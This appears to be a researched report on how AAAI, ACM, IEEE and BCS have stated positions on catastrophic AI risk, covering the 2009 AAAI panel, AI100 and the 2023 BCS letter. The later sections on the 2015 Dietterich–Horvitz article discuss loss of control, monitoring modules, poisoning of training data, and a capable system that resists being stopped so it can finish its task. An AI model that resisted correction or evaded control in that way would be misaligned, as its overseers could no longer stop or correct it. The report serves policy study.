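# Official positions of AAAI and other professional societies on long-term AI risk

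## How a computing society states a position

Professional societies in computing are membership organisations for people who study, build or run computer systems. They hold conferences, publish journals, write codes of ethics and advise governments. Since 2008, several of them, or people prominent in them, have considered whether artificial intelligence could do harm on a very large scale. They have responded with panel reports, open letters, ethics codes, technical guidance and member surveys, which don't all carry equal weight. For example, a letter signed by nineteen past and present officers expresses the views of those nineteen people, and the society itself may not have taken a position.

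### The four societies

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), founded in 1979, is the scientific society of AI researchers. It is a California nonprofit whose purpose under its bylaws is to promote "research in, and responsible use of, artificial intelligence". It has thousands of members, making it the smallest of the four societies, and its field is the closest to this report's subject.

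The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), founded in 1947, covers all of computing. It had nearly 100,000 members from 190 countries when it revised its ethics code in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*.

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, includes engineers of every kind, many of whom do not work on AI. Its past president, Coughlin (2025), reported in *Ethics in AI and Humanity's Sustainability* that it had more than 460,000 members in over 190 countries, including more than 171,000 students. IEEE contains 39 technical societies, including the IEEE Computer Society, as well as IEEE-USA, which handles policy in the United States, and the IEEE Standards Association. Several of these units publish their own positions, which regularly causes confusion about what IEEE's position is.

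BCS, formerly the British Computer Society, is the United Kingdom's chartered institute for information technology. It has roughly 70,000 members and represents working IT professionals more than researchers. Its royal charter lets it award professional titles.

### The terms of the debate

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a civilisation, including human extinction. *Existential risk* is the narrower chance that AI ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects.

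*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop what AI systems do. It is one of several routes to catastrophe. A group could also kill a great many people by using an AI system that remained under its control to design a pathogen.

An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in machine intelligence that begins when machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. The statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase. AAAI cited his writings in 2008 when it announced its first panel on the long-term future of AI, and it asked the panel to respond to fears that humans would lose control of intelligent machines.

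*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary, which matters when comparing documents from different years. The 2008 announcement mentioned "human-level" abilities "along a variety of dimensions" and did not use the term AGI. AAAI's 2025 panel gave AGI its own chapter, so the two panels may not have been judging the same thing.

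### Seven kinds of statement, ranked by authority

A statement counts as a society's *official position* when a body authorised to speak for the society has adopted it. The first four kinds in the table can meet this test, but the last three qualify only if the society later adopts their contents through one of the first four.

| Kind of statement | Who approves it | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
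| Resolution of the council or the members | The governing board, or a majority of voting members | The society |
| Statement of an authorised policy committee or unit | That body's leadership, usually with a check from above | The committee or unit |
| Code of ethics | The governing council | Every member |
| Technical standard or guidance | A standards board or a unit's governing body | Whoever adopts it |
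| Presidential panel | The panel's own members | Nobody |
| Leadership letter | The signatories | Nobody beyond the signatories |
| Member survey | Nobody | Nobody |

IEEE has the most explicit rules for stating a position. Its Board of Directors approves position statements on behalf of the whole membership, according to IEEE's *Policy Positions* (2026). In an earlier edition of its policy manual, IEEE (2017) defined such a statement as "a definitive statement of IEEE's corporate position on a matter of public policy". No IEEE unit may contradict one. Most expire at the end of the year of their third anniversary unless the Board renews them.

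Under the same manual, IEEE and its units should normally stay silent on subjects where no broad consensus exists, unless the text acknowledges the contrary views of a significant minority. The suggested alternative is a white paper, which sets out risks and options but may not recommend anything. IEEE's default in 2017 on a subject as contested as AI and human extinction was, then, to publish no position, or one that acknowledged the dissent.

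AAAI has much less formal procedure for taking a position. Its bylaws have no article on public statements, so the power to make one comes from a general clause that lets the Executive Council exercise all corporate powers. The Council has sixteen voting seats: four officers and twelve councillors whom the members elect. Six committee chairs also sit on it without a vote. A majority makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, so at a thinly attended meeting fewer than ten people could commit AAAI to a position on catastrophic risk.

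AAAI's regular members can also act by majority vote, at a meeting or by written ballot, and a large enough group of them can call a special meeting. As a charity under US tax law, AAAI may not intervene in election campaigns or make lobbying a substantial part of its work, but these restrictions would not stop it from stating a view about risk.

In an early use of its power to take positions, the ACM Council passed a resolution on 8 October 1984 about the unreliability of computers in systems whose failure could endanger the public. Neumann (1986), in *RISKS-1.46*, lists the resolution as the first item in the first issue (1 August 1985) of the computer-risks forum he moderated for an ACM committee.

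In *The Boundaries of Responsibility*, the historian Devin Kennedy (2025) studies a public statement that computer scientists released in 1984, very probably this one. Kennedy places it in a period of widespread worry about "societal vulnerability", the havoc that computer breakdowns could cause in finance, healthcare and government. Since the Vietnam War, technologists had pressed ACM and similar institutions to take political positions, above all against military uses of computing. In Kennedy's account, computer scientists used the statement to refuse those calls and take a narrower approach to harm and professional responsibility. If the two documents are the same, ACM's Council was willing to take a formal position on whether computers could fail dangerously, but not on what governments should use them for.

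**Policy committees and units.** ACM's US Technology Policy Committee deals with American governments, and ACM's Technology Policy Council, which is above it, oversees policy work worldwide. Under the *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), a subcommittee drafts a statement, the full committee reviews it and comments, and then the committee's Executive Committee and ACM's management give final approval. Neither ACM's members nor the ACM Council vote on it. A statement approved this way is official because ACM chartered the committee for this purpose, but the approval comes from a handful of appointed people.

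IEEE lets its units publish positions within their own field or region. The unit's governing body must first approve each position. At the Computer Society, this is the Board of Governors, under the IEEE Computer Society's *Policies & Procedures Manual and Operations Handbooks* (2024). The IEEE Standards Association's own Board of Governors has the same role. The Global Policy Caucus, a central group of volunteers, must then review and approve the text. The caucus also advises IEEE's president and Board on public policy, according to IEEE's *About The Global Policy Caucus*.

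IEEE-USA's approval process has the most steps. As IEEE-USA describes it, a proposed statement passes from a committee to a vice president and a Government Relations Council, then through a communications review, and finally to the board. The board voted to adopt a position on AI, *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 17 November 2023. The statement is an official position of IEEE-USA but not of IEEE, and the 2017 manual required every unit to print a disclaimer making that distinction. If the manual's rule on expiry still holds, the statement lapses on 31 December 2026 unless the board updates it.

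Codes of ethics rank third because they set duties of conduct, and a society can tell its members to avoid harm without taking any view on how likely an AI catastrophe is. The ranking is awkward because a code has the same authority as a resolution and reaches further. For the 2018 revision of ACM's code, a task force drafted a text, took comments and redrafted it before recommending it to the ACM Council for approval, a process that Communications of the ACM described in advance. ACM expects every member to follow the code and runs a complaints procedure for violations. AAAI adapted its own code from ACM's.

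**Standards and guidance.** A technical standard describes how to do a task, such as documenting a system's risks. Engineers don't have to follow it unless a contract or law requires it. IEEE's white papers have about the same standing. A governing body approves them, but they don't commit anyone to a policy.

**Presidential panels.** AAAI's bylaws allow the president, with the consent of the three other senior officers, to set up committees that study issues and make recommendations to the Executive Council. The Council can accept a committee's findings, shelve them or never discuss them.

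For AAAI's March 2025 report (AAAI, 2025), Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who was then the association's president, chose a panel of 24 experienced AI researchers. They worked with her on 17 topics in AI research from summer 2024 to spring 2025, holding monthly calls and one full-day meeting. A notice after her introduction describes the findings as "opinions of the panel members" that do not represent their institutions or companies.

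This report does not appear to be AAAI's own view, although AAAI's name is in the title, its president picked the authors, and its office staff supported the work. Rossi's account of how the study came about mentions no vote by the Executive Council or the members, and under the bylaws one or the other would have to act before the findings became AAAI's. A news story that credits the panel's conclusions to AAAI overlooks this requirement. The notice doesn't fully settle the question, since "institutions or companies" most naturally means the universities and firms that employ the panel, and AAAI isn't mentioned.

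**Leadership letters.** In 2023, nineteen past, current and incoming AAAI leaders published a letter on managing the progress of AI. They wrote as "researchers who have served in leadership positions", and AAAI hosts the letter on its website. According to the terms of office printed beside their names, only three were serving officers at the time, too few to carry a vote of AAAI's sixteen-seat Council. These were Rossi as president, Stephen Smith as president-elect and Bart Selman as immediate past president.

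This letter also ends with a disclaimer that separates the signatories' views from those of "their institutions" and doesn't mention AAAI. But the body makes clear that the signatories aren't speaking for AAAI. They encourage "the AAAI and its members" to expand their work on safety, ethics and societal effects, which they wouldn't do if they were speaking for the association.

IEEE's rules would treat such a letter similarly. Under the 2017 manual, a letter or speech that states IEEE's position must normally be based on a position statement already in force. Members may still write to governments as private citizens and mention their volunteer posts, provided they make clear that they aren't representing IEEE.

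Letters and panels also draw on the same small group. Eight of the nineteen signatories of the 2023 letter sat on the 2025 panel: Rossi, Selman, Yolanda Gil, Subbarao Kambhampati, Thomas Dietterich, Henry Kautz, Eric Horvitz and Alan Mackworth. The letter and the panel's report are therefore only partly independent evidence of what AAAI thinks.

**Member surveys.** A survey has the least authority of the seven, although it collects views from far more people than a panel or a letter does. AAAI's staff prepared one for the 2025 panel, and 475 people answered it. About a fifth of them were students, who cannot vote under AAAI's bylaws, so even a lopsided result would not show how a ballot would go. The Executive Council does not have to act on the answers.

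## The case for reassurance made by AAAI in 2009 and the British Computer Society in 2023

Two computing societies have lent their names to the view that people need not fear an AI catastrophe. In August 2009 the chairs of an AAAI presidential panel reported that its members doubted humans would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. In July 2023 BCS published an open letter denying that AI was an existential threat, and more than 1,370 people signed it. The AAAI panel spent longer on the question and explained more of its reasoning, which can now be judged against later developments in AI.

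### Why AAAI convened the panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the study in 2008 as AAAI's president. By then, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil had excited Silicon Valley with his forecast of a "singularity", when machines would overtake human intelligence and transform life. Others, such as Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy, found the prospect frightening. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said he had felt that AAAI would eventually have to make some statement about these ideas. He compared their appeal to that of the Rapture, when, in some Christian belief, the faithful ascend to heaven.

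The panel's terms of reference went beyond a reply to Kurzweil. AAAI asked the members to consider which successes AI might have and when, what legal, ethical and economic problems might follow, and whether research guidelines or limits on the behaviour of autonomous systems would help. It also asked them to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", wording that partly presumes the answer. The panel therefore had to assess whether the fears were sound and also respond to a worried public. Grosz and Stone, who both sat on the panel, recalled in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that Horvitz had intended a largely internal reflection by the field.

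The panel had 25 members, including its co-chairs, Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University, and nearly all were AI researchers. The members also included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Wallach and Allen, who had just written a book on artificial moral agents, remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from the machine ethics community took part in the panel's meeting. The panel also did not include Kurzweil, Joy or anyone else whose predictions it was assessing.

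### From phone calls to Asilomar

Members worked in three subgroups, by email and phone, from mid-2008. AAAI lists 19 of the 25 as attending the only face-to-face meeting, on 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The New York Times dated the meeting to 25 February, but that was a Wednesday, and *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009), a report for New Scientist, described a weekend gathering.

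Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for splicing genes from one organism into another. The biologists had already halted some experiments out of concern about biohazards, and the meeting led to guidelines under which the research continued.

| Subgroup | Chair | What it examined | What it asked for |
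| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pace, concerns and control | David McAllester | An intelligence explosion and loss of control | Research on verifying complex systems, a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and outreach to the public |
| Shorter-term challenges | Milind Tambe | Privacy, criminal uses of AI, and handovers of control between people and machines | Work on security and privacy, and on AI that can explain its reasoning |
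| Ethics and law | David Waltz | Liability for machines' decisions, and machines that imitate emotion | More research, with ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars involved |

The panel first presented its conclusions to other researchers on 15 July 2009, in a one-hour session at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. The conference programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists Horvitz and Selman as moderators and six other panel members as speakers, including Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester, who had led the work on loss of control.

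Speakers at the session reported unanimous agreement that human-level AI, meaning a system with expertise across a range of domains, was possible in principle. Members disagreed about when it might arrive, and Campbell said their estimates ran from 20 years to 1,000. Most accepted that an intelligence explosion was possible in theory but doubted that it would happen in the foreseeable future. "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries," said Thomas Dietterich, a member from Oregon State University.

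The press coverage that month was more alarming than anything the panel later published. The New York Times opened its story with scientists debating limits on research that might lead to loss of human control, and reported Horvitz's suggestion that some work might belong in a high-security laboratory. Campbell quoted Horvitz's warning that researchers were close to building systems too complex and opaque to understand. Mitchell told The New York Times that Asilomar had changed his thinking. He had arrived believing Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off and left wanting to speak out, particularly about the vast amounts of data that companies and others were collecting on people's private lives.

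### What the panel found and what it asked for

Horvitz and Selman published AAAI's interim report in August 2009. In it they described "overall skepticism" among the members about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They gave no probability or date.

The term "large-scale" allows for smaller failures, which the members took seriously. They agreed on the value of research into understanding and verifying the range of behaviours a complex system might show, to "minimize unexpected outcomes". Verifying a system here means establishing, by proof or systematic testing, that it will stay within set limits. AI safety researchers still call for this work, which the panel supported even though it thought the danger remote.

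Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of the forms one could take. They expected technical work to show how likely each form was, what risks it carried and how it might turn out. McAllester's subgroup also suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and why scientists felt comfortable. But if researchers still needed to define an intelligence explosion before they could judge its likelihood, they were in a weak position to assure the public that it was unlikely.

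The panel was more cautious about crime. Horvitz and Selman described malware that could learn about a person or an organisation over a long period and then act in secret. They knew of no such attack, but they called for vigilance and for new work in security, cryptography and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". The speakers at IJCAI had described a more specific threat, a virus that would monitor a victim's texts, voice, diary and bank details on a smartphone and then impersonate the victim. Most of the researchers thought they could build one themselves, and Mitchell said that if they could, organised criminals could too.

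The absence of a known attack did not reassure the panel about malware, and it recommended vigilance. It could have reasoned the same way about loss of control, and partly did when it asked for verification research, but there it recommended reassuring the public. The difference is defensible because members could picture the malware in detail and knew how to write it, while nobody knew how to build a machine that could escape human control.

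### The final report that never appeared

The interim report begins by noting that the panel had not yet issued its final report. The New York Times had reported that one was expected by the end of 2009. A scholarly book about the singularity reprinted the interim report in 2012, with an abstract that still described the final report as forthcoming. As of 2026, AAAI's web page on the panel has only the chairs' report and the slides from the IJCAI session. When Grosz and Stone wrote about the panel in 2018, they directed readers to the same page for the panel's findings.

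A final report almost certainly never appeared, although the chairs had said they wanted a document like the one from the 1975 meeting, crisp enough for scientists and the public to use. They left a summary of a few pages that doesn't include the arguments behind its judgement on catastrophe, a vote count or a statement from anyone who disagreed. The summary is also the chairs' account of the panel's views, which makes it even further from an official AAAI position.

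One online commenter complained of finding no justification from the panel for its position. The complaint is mostly fair, but the members did recommend sharing their rationale, and readers can piece together parts of it from the interim report, Campbell's story and slides that Selman presented some years later. Those parts amount to three claims: AI was progressing slowly, the alarm came from people outside the field, and AI in 2009 faced nothing like the emergency of 1975.

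### Slow progress

Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and that AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Campbell reported a narrower reason for doubting an explosion: no project then under way looked likely to lead to systems that could improve themselves.

Both statements were reasonable descriptions of AI in 2009. They are weaker as grounds for a forecast, because an intelligence explosion would by definition break with the previous pace of progress. The panel's summary was also more reassuring than its own estimates. At least one member thought human-level AI might be only 20 years away, in 2029. The interim report contains no argument about what would happen after human-level AI arrived, which anyone who took that estimate seriously needed.

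Selman himself gave the best evidence against this premise. Looking back on the panel five years later in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he wrote that progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically and that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. Machine perception had finally started to work. In 2005 the self-driving car Stanley had driven "blind", in Selman's word, because vision software was so poor. Now robots could see and hear, and researchers could apply decades of existing work on planning and reasoning to what the robots perceived.

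Much of the change came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Selman dated its core ideas to the mid-1980s and said they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He said the field had not predicted the advance because many researchers had moved away from neural networks. So when the panel judged the field's prospects in 2009, the method that would transform AI was more than twenty years old but still lacked the hardware and data it needed.

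Grosz (2015), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, later listed among the panel's findings the possibility of "technical surprises" that would bring a jump in capabilities, with deep learning as the example. The interim report mentions neither such surprises nor deep learning, and given Selman's recollection the example looks like hindsight.

People who were worried at the time did not foresee events precisely either. The Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the risk of an intelligence explosion, argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) that past disappointments did not guarantee future ones. The paper agreed that nobody could be confident of human-level AI within a few decades. But it cited better algorithms, bigger research budgets, faster hardware, enormous datasets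 and insights from neuroscience, and concluded that safety planning should allow for human-level AI in the medium term. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues also suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight, which looks doubtful after Selman's account of deep learning. Still, their conclusion did not depend on knowing which route would work, and because they allowed for surprise, their reasoning on this point has held up better than the panel's.

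### Alarm from outside the field

The interim report attributes the sense of urgency to "non-experts", citing as examples Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same title. In his slides, Selman recalled more bluntly that the warnings had come from outside AI and that panel members felt they were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

An observer has some reason to side with the people who build a technology when they are calm about it and outsiders are frightened. But the outsiders here included the mathematician and statistician I. J. Good, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, and Joy, who had co-founded a major computer company, not only the science fiction readers whom the interim report describes. The insiders could not agree to within a factor of fifty on when human-level AI would arrive. Their expertise in building the systems of 2009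 evidently did not make them good at this kind of forecast.

One panel member, McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, expected the singularity that the others doubted. He discussed it with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow shortly after the story in The New York Times. According to Fortnow (2009), in *The Singularity*, McAllester would not commit to a date but said that the singularity could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually.

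McAllester expected two milestones. The first, which he called "operational sentience", would come when people could converse easily with computers. They would notice it when automated help systems became genuinely helpful, and later computers would be fun to talk to. The second was the "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer repeatedly improves itself. His argument depended on humans being, in effect, very elaborate computers, a premise Fortnow rejected. The first milestone has since arrived, in roughly the form McAllester described and within the period he allowed.

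None of this appears in the interim report. The chairs wrote of "overall" scepticism, which allows for a dissenter, but a reader would not guess that he led the subgroup whose conclusions they were summarising. Grosz's 2015 slides are more open and record differences of opinion within the AI community about loss of control and about utopian and dystopian futures.

The premise that only outsiders worry about AI risk is now out of date. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Some of the 2009 panelists have also become much more concerned. Neither these views nor the calm of 2009 can show whether the concern is justified.

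### No emergency like that of 1975

Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar for its symbolism but carefully limited the comparison. The biologists who met there in 1975 had to respond urgently to a new ability to modify genes, and some of their research was under a moratorium. AI in 2009 had no such breakthrough or moratorium.

In his slides, Selman contrasted AI research with recombinant DNA research. Recombinant DNA experiments posed immediate risks to researchers and the population, which physical containment did much to reduce. AI researchers could perhaps agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition or the autonomy that self-driving cars need. He thought it more promising to agree on safeguards within AI systems, such as provable constraints on behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors the running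 system.

This is the panel's soundest premise, and it justifies not calling for a moratorium in 2009, but it isn't evidence that loss of control is unlikely in the long run. If anything, Selman's contrast is a reason to start early, since a technology that can't be confined to a laboratory will be harder to deal with once it becomes dangerous. Paul Berg, the Nobel laureate who organised the 1975 meeting, made a related point about public opinion to The New York Times. He thought scientists should engage the public before the two sides became entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food.

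Together, the three premises support the conclusion that AI researchers in 2009 had no reason to stop work and that nearer problems deserved more of their attention, but they do not justify telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely at any date.

### What critics said

Bill Hibbard, who had already written about the dangers of superintelligent machines, objected to the panel's wish to calm people down in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010). He predicted that machines much more intelligent than humans would probably exist within the lifetime of children already born. He allowed that people might not need to fear losing control of these machines, but he worried about who would own them. Because the machines would serve their owners, he argued, they could bring mass unemployment, the end of privacy, and robot armies that made dictators unassailable. He also argued that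 if people could buy greater intelligence for themselves, the rich would move permanently ahead of everyone else. The panel's reassurance was about machines escaping human control and did not address these dangers.

The 2012 reprint came with two commentaries. In one, the AI researcher Itamar Arel said the panel's report reflected the disappointment of a field that had waited too long for a breakthrough. He thought a breakthrough might well come in the not so distant future, and named deep learning as a promising line of work. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and to ask how long people could control its course, how to keep it from adversaries and whether they could prevent a catastrophe. He wrote that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

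The other commentator was Vinge, whose writings AAAI had cited in setting up the panel. He mostly agreed with the chairs and particularly liked their call for better collaboration between people and machines. He considered such collaboration and continued discussion of the issues the most important ways to secure a good outcome. He thought the singularity was unlike climate change because talk of it was only partly about avoiding disaster, and more and more people would join the effort for happy reasons.

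### The One Hundred Year Study on AI

Horvitz thought one year had been too short to deal with many of the questions. *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014) set out a successor to the panel, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford University agreed to host. A standing committee appoints a new panel about every five years to assess the state of AI and its effects on people, and the cycle is meant to continue for at least a century. AI100 belongs to Stanford and does not speak for AAAI, but it began as a continuation of the AAAI panel, and several of the same people have run it.

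Loss of control was one of the 18 topics in Horvitz's memo. He asked whether it was possible, how it might happen and what research could make it less likely. These questions were more open than the wording of 2009, but parts of the older attitude remained. He wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and he worried that fear of losing control might slow or shut down valuable research. He also expected the harm from delays in using AI, for example in hospitals, to keep outweighing the concerns some people had voiced.

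The first AI100 report, written by a panel of 17 chaired by Peter Stone, appeared in September 2016. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The word "imminent" limits that finding, as does the panel's task, which was to look 15 years ahead at daily life in North American cities. The report covered eight areas, including transport, healthcare and education, and excluded military uses. Grosz and Stone explained that the panel had deliberately given little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, to produce a balanced and sober assessment. This made for a readable report on cities, but it also meant setting aside some of the arguments that a study of catastrophic risk would need to examine.

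A news story republished by gotcha! reported the reactions of two researchers who took the risk more seriously. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, agreed that there was no imminent threat but asked whether the report was too optimistic. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, suggested that the panel had too quickly dismissed the risks from unforeseen technological shifts. He called its claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible "controversial".

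Later developments have supported Tegmark's criticism. In their 2018 article, Grosz and Stone separated AI built for one task from a "general purpose AI" that could make any device more intelligent, and wrote that the second "remains science fiction". They reasoned that a machine that can drive a car cannot fold laundry because the two tasks need very different algorithms. That was true of the systems they knew, but ChatGPT came out four years later, and companies were soon building a single model into many kinds of products.

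The second report, in 2021, focused more on harms that were already visible. According to Stanford HAI's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence*, it concluded that computer scientists must work with experts in law and the social sciences to minimise AI's pitfalls. It did not replace the 2016 finding with a warning about loss of control.

The third report came out in November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) described its theme as the spread of AI into ordinary life. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) picked out its claims that scaling, or improving models by making them bigger, is hitting limits, and that the public has had little say in how AI develops. The claim about scaling recalls the 2009 panel's remarks on slow progress and deserves similar caution, because AI systems kept improving quickly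 throughout 2026. The panel member Iyad Rahwan discussed the growing concentration of AI power in the Max Planck Society's *AI has become a major force shaping our world*. None of these headline points revises the judgement of 2016.

The clearest change came from the people who run AI100, writing in their own names. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), by the study's founder and three of its leaders, lists ten priorities, the last of which is catastrophic outcomes. The four wanted researchers to anticipate and simulate such threats, including pathogens designed with AI and "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". They also wanted laws to stop the deployment of powerful systems that fail to meet standards of due diligence. Three of them, Horvitz, Stone and Sheila McIlraith, had been members of the 2009 panel. The four did not say how likely a catastrophe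 was, so they did not strictly contradict the panel's scepticism, but they dropped its advice to reassure people.

### The BCS letter of July 2023

BCS offered its reassurance in a very different climate, when alarm was also coming from within the field. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter called for a six-month halt in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Prominent AI researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed it.

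The BCS letter, only a few sentences long, states that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and that it will be a transformative force for good if people make the right critical decisions about its development and use. It calls on the United Kingdom to lead in setting professional and technical standards for AI work, supported by a code of conduct, international collaboration and properly resourced regulation.

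BCS collected signatures for its letter through an open call, and more than 1,370 people signed. They came from business, universities, public bodies and think tanks, and none of them ran a leading AI company. Rashik Parmar, then BCS's chief executive, presented the letter as evidence that the British technology community did not believe in a nightmare of evil robot overlords. An open call cannot show that, because nobody knows how many people saw the letter and disagreed. Even if every signatory belonged to BCS, they would make up about 2% of its members. The pause letter has the same limitation, although it attracted far more signatures.

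BCS's companion paper, *Helping AI Grow Up Without Pressing Pause*, argues that some countries and companies would ignore a pause because they stand to gain so much from advanced AI. A pause would therefore hold back the developers who obeyed it while less scrupulous ones continued in secret. BCS preferred to let development continue in the open and make it more responsible through standards of transparency and ethics.

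This is a serious argument, and BCS is well placed to make it. Many AI harms arise in its members' workplaces, when someone buys a system without testing it or a manager overrules an engineer's doubts. Professional standards give that engineer some backing. They can also take effect immediately, without a treaty or agreement on whether AI could end humanity. People could support most of what BCS asked for whether they put the chance of extinction at 10% or at zero.

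For the same reason, the argument does little to support the letter's opening claim. If rivals would cheat on a pause, a pause is a poor remedy, but the danger could still be real. A race among developers who cannot trust one another is a common explanation of how a catastrophe might happen. The letter offers no evidence that AI poses no existential threat. The AAAI panel had at least said why it was sceptical and asked for research that might prove it wrong.

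The letter's wording is also a problem. It flatly denies that AI is an existential threat, but the promise that follows depends on people making the right decisions, and BCS does not say what happens if they make the wrong ones. On a charitable reading, BCS meant that AI is not *inevitably* an existential threat. Most signatories of the extinction statement could accept that, since they wanted work to reduce a risk and did not think the outcome was settled. If the letter is taken literally, it contradicts them without giving a reason.

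BCS's remedy, a code of conduct, makes people answerable for careless or dishonest work. It would do less about a system that behaves in ways its developers did not intend and cannot detect, because every professional involved might have followed the code. The research on verification that the AAAI panel had requested fourteen years earlier is more relevant to that case.

BCS developed the letter's practical proposals in a 2024 report, *Living with AI and Emerging Technologies*, which argued that everyone in a high-stakes AI role should be a registered professional who meets independent standards of ethics, accountability and competence. The report came in the aftermath of the Post Office scandal, in which British courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters based on data from faulty accounting software called Horizon.

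## AAAI presidents on managing every kind of AI risk through research

Several AAAI presidents have taken a position between that of BCS, which denied that AI was an existential threat, and that of the pause letter, which called for a halt. They accept long-term risk as a fair subject for research, but they list it alongside software errors, criminal misuse, bias and lost jobs, and want more research on all of these risks rather than a halt to development. Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, and Eric Horvitz set out this view in a 2015 article. In April 2023, nineteen present, past and incoming presidents signed a letter expressing a similar view.

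### How the 2015 article came about

Dietterich, who had sat on the 2009 panel, thought its meeting was interesting but produced few concrete results, according to *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), interview notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell. He wanted computer scientists to discuss AI safety with lawyers, philosophers and economists, and thought AAAI would be an excellent organiser of these discussions. He said AI researchers might not be the best judges of safety, just as the developers of jet propulsion might not have known whether others would use it to break speed records or to build bombers.

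He saw no evidence that a chain reaction of self-improving machines was likely, though he didn't rule one out. One of his reasons was that CALO, a digital assistant that the US defence research agency DARPA funded in the 2000s, could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. This is weak evidence for a forecast, because it was a limitation of one program on the hardware of its day.

*Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) appeared on 26 January 2015, during AAAI's winter meeting in Austin. It responded to a year of warnings from several famous people that AI threatened humanity. This first version listed three technical risks and placed "AI doomsday scenarios" closer to science fiction than to science fact. A post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about superintelligent machines, presented the article as playing down existential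 risk. Other users objected that the post had cut off the quotation just before a call for more work on safety, and the post's title now reads *(misleading title removed)*. The poster also had a better criticism, that Dietterich and Horvitz had not engaged with the idea that superintelligence would make control a different and harder kind of problem.

They published a revised version, *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), in the October 2015 issue of Communications of the ACM. The revision omits the remark about science fiction, lists five risks instead of three, and adds a passage on superintelligence.

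### Five classes of risk

The first risk on the list is bugs. Engineers already test the software in autopilots and spacecraft to a very high standard, and Dietterich and Horvitz wanted similar practices for AI. They also saw two added difficulties, since nobody could guarantee the behaviour of a system that had learned from data, and such a system would meet situations its designers had not foreseen. They suggested a monitoring process that compares the system's actions with the designer's intentions and intervenes or raises an alarm when the two diverge.

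AI also gives cyberattackers new targets. They can change what a system does by tampering with its training data or with the trade-offs written into its goals. Dietterich and Horvitz thought AI should not control high-stakes decisions until people could be confident it would survive a large-scale attack.

Dietterich and Horvitz named the third class of risk after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. In their example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles per hour, endangering pedestrians and other drivers. The car is following the instruction literally, without any bug or hack, and the passenger did not think to specify that nobody should be killed. Dietterich and Horvitz proposed building systems that work out what people intend, consider whether most people would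 find the resulting behaviour reasonable, and stop to ask when unsure.

This is the alignment problem under an older name. Dietterich and Horvitz described many of the stories about out-of-control superintelligence as variations on it, which is a fair account of the cause but leaves out an important difference. The passenger can shout or reach for the brake, but a much more capable system might have a reason to prevent people from stopping it, since it could not then finish its task. The advice that AI should always be open to feedback depends on the system accepting correction, and in a loss of control it no longer does.

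Shared autonomy, the fourth class, covers handovers between people and machines. Some airline accidents happened after pilots took over from an autopilot without clearly understanding what the aircraft was doing. AI could help by predicting when it will need a human and briefing that person in time.

The last class of risk is economic. Dietterich and Horvitz cited evidence that automation was partly responsible for the growing gap between national income per person and the median wage. They said dealing with this would take economics and public policy as well as computer science.

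### Superintelligence in the 2015 article

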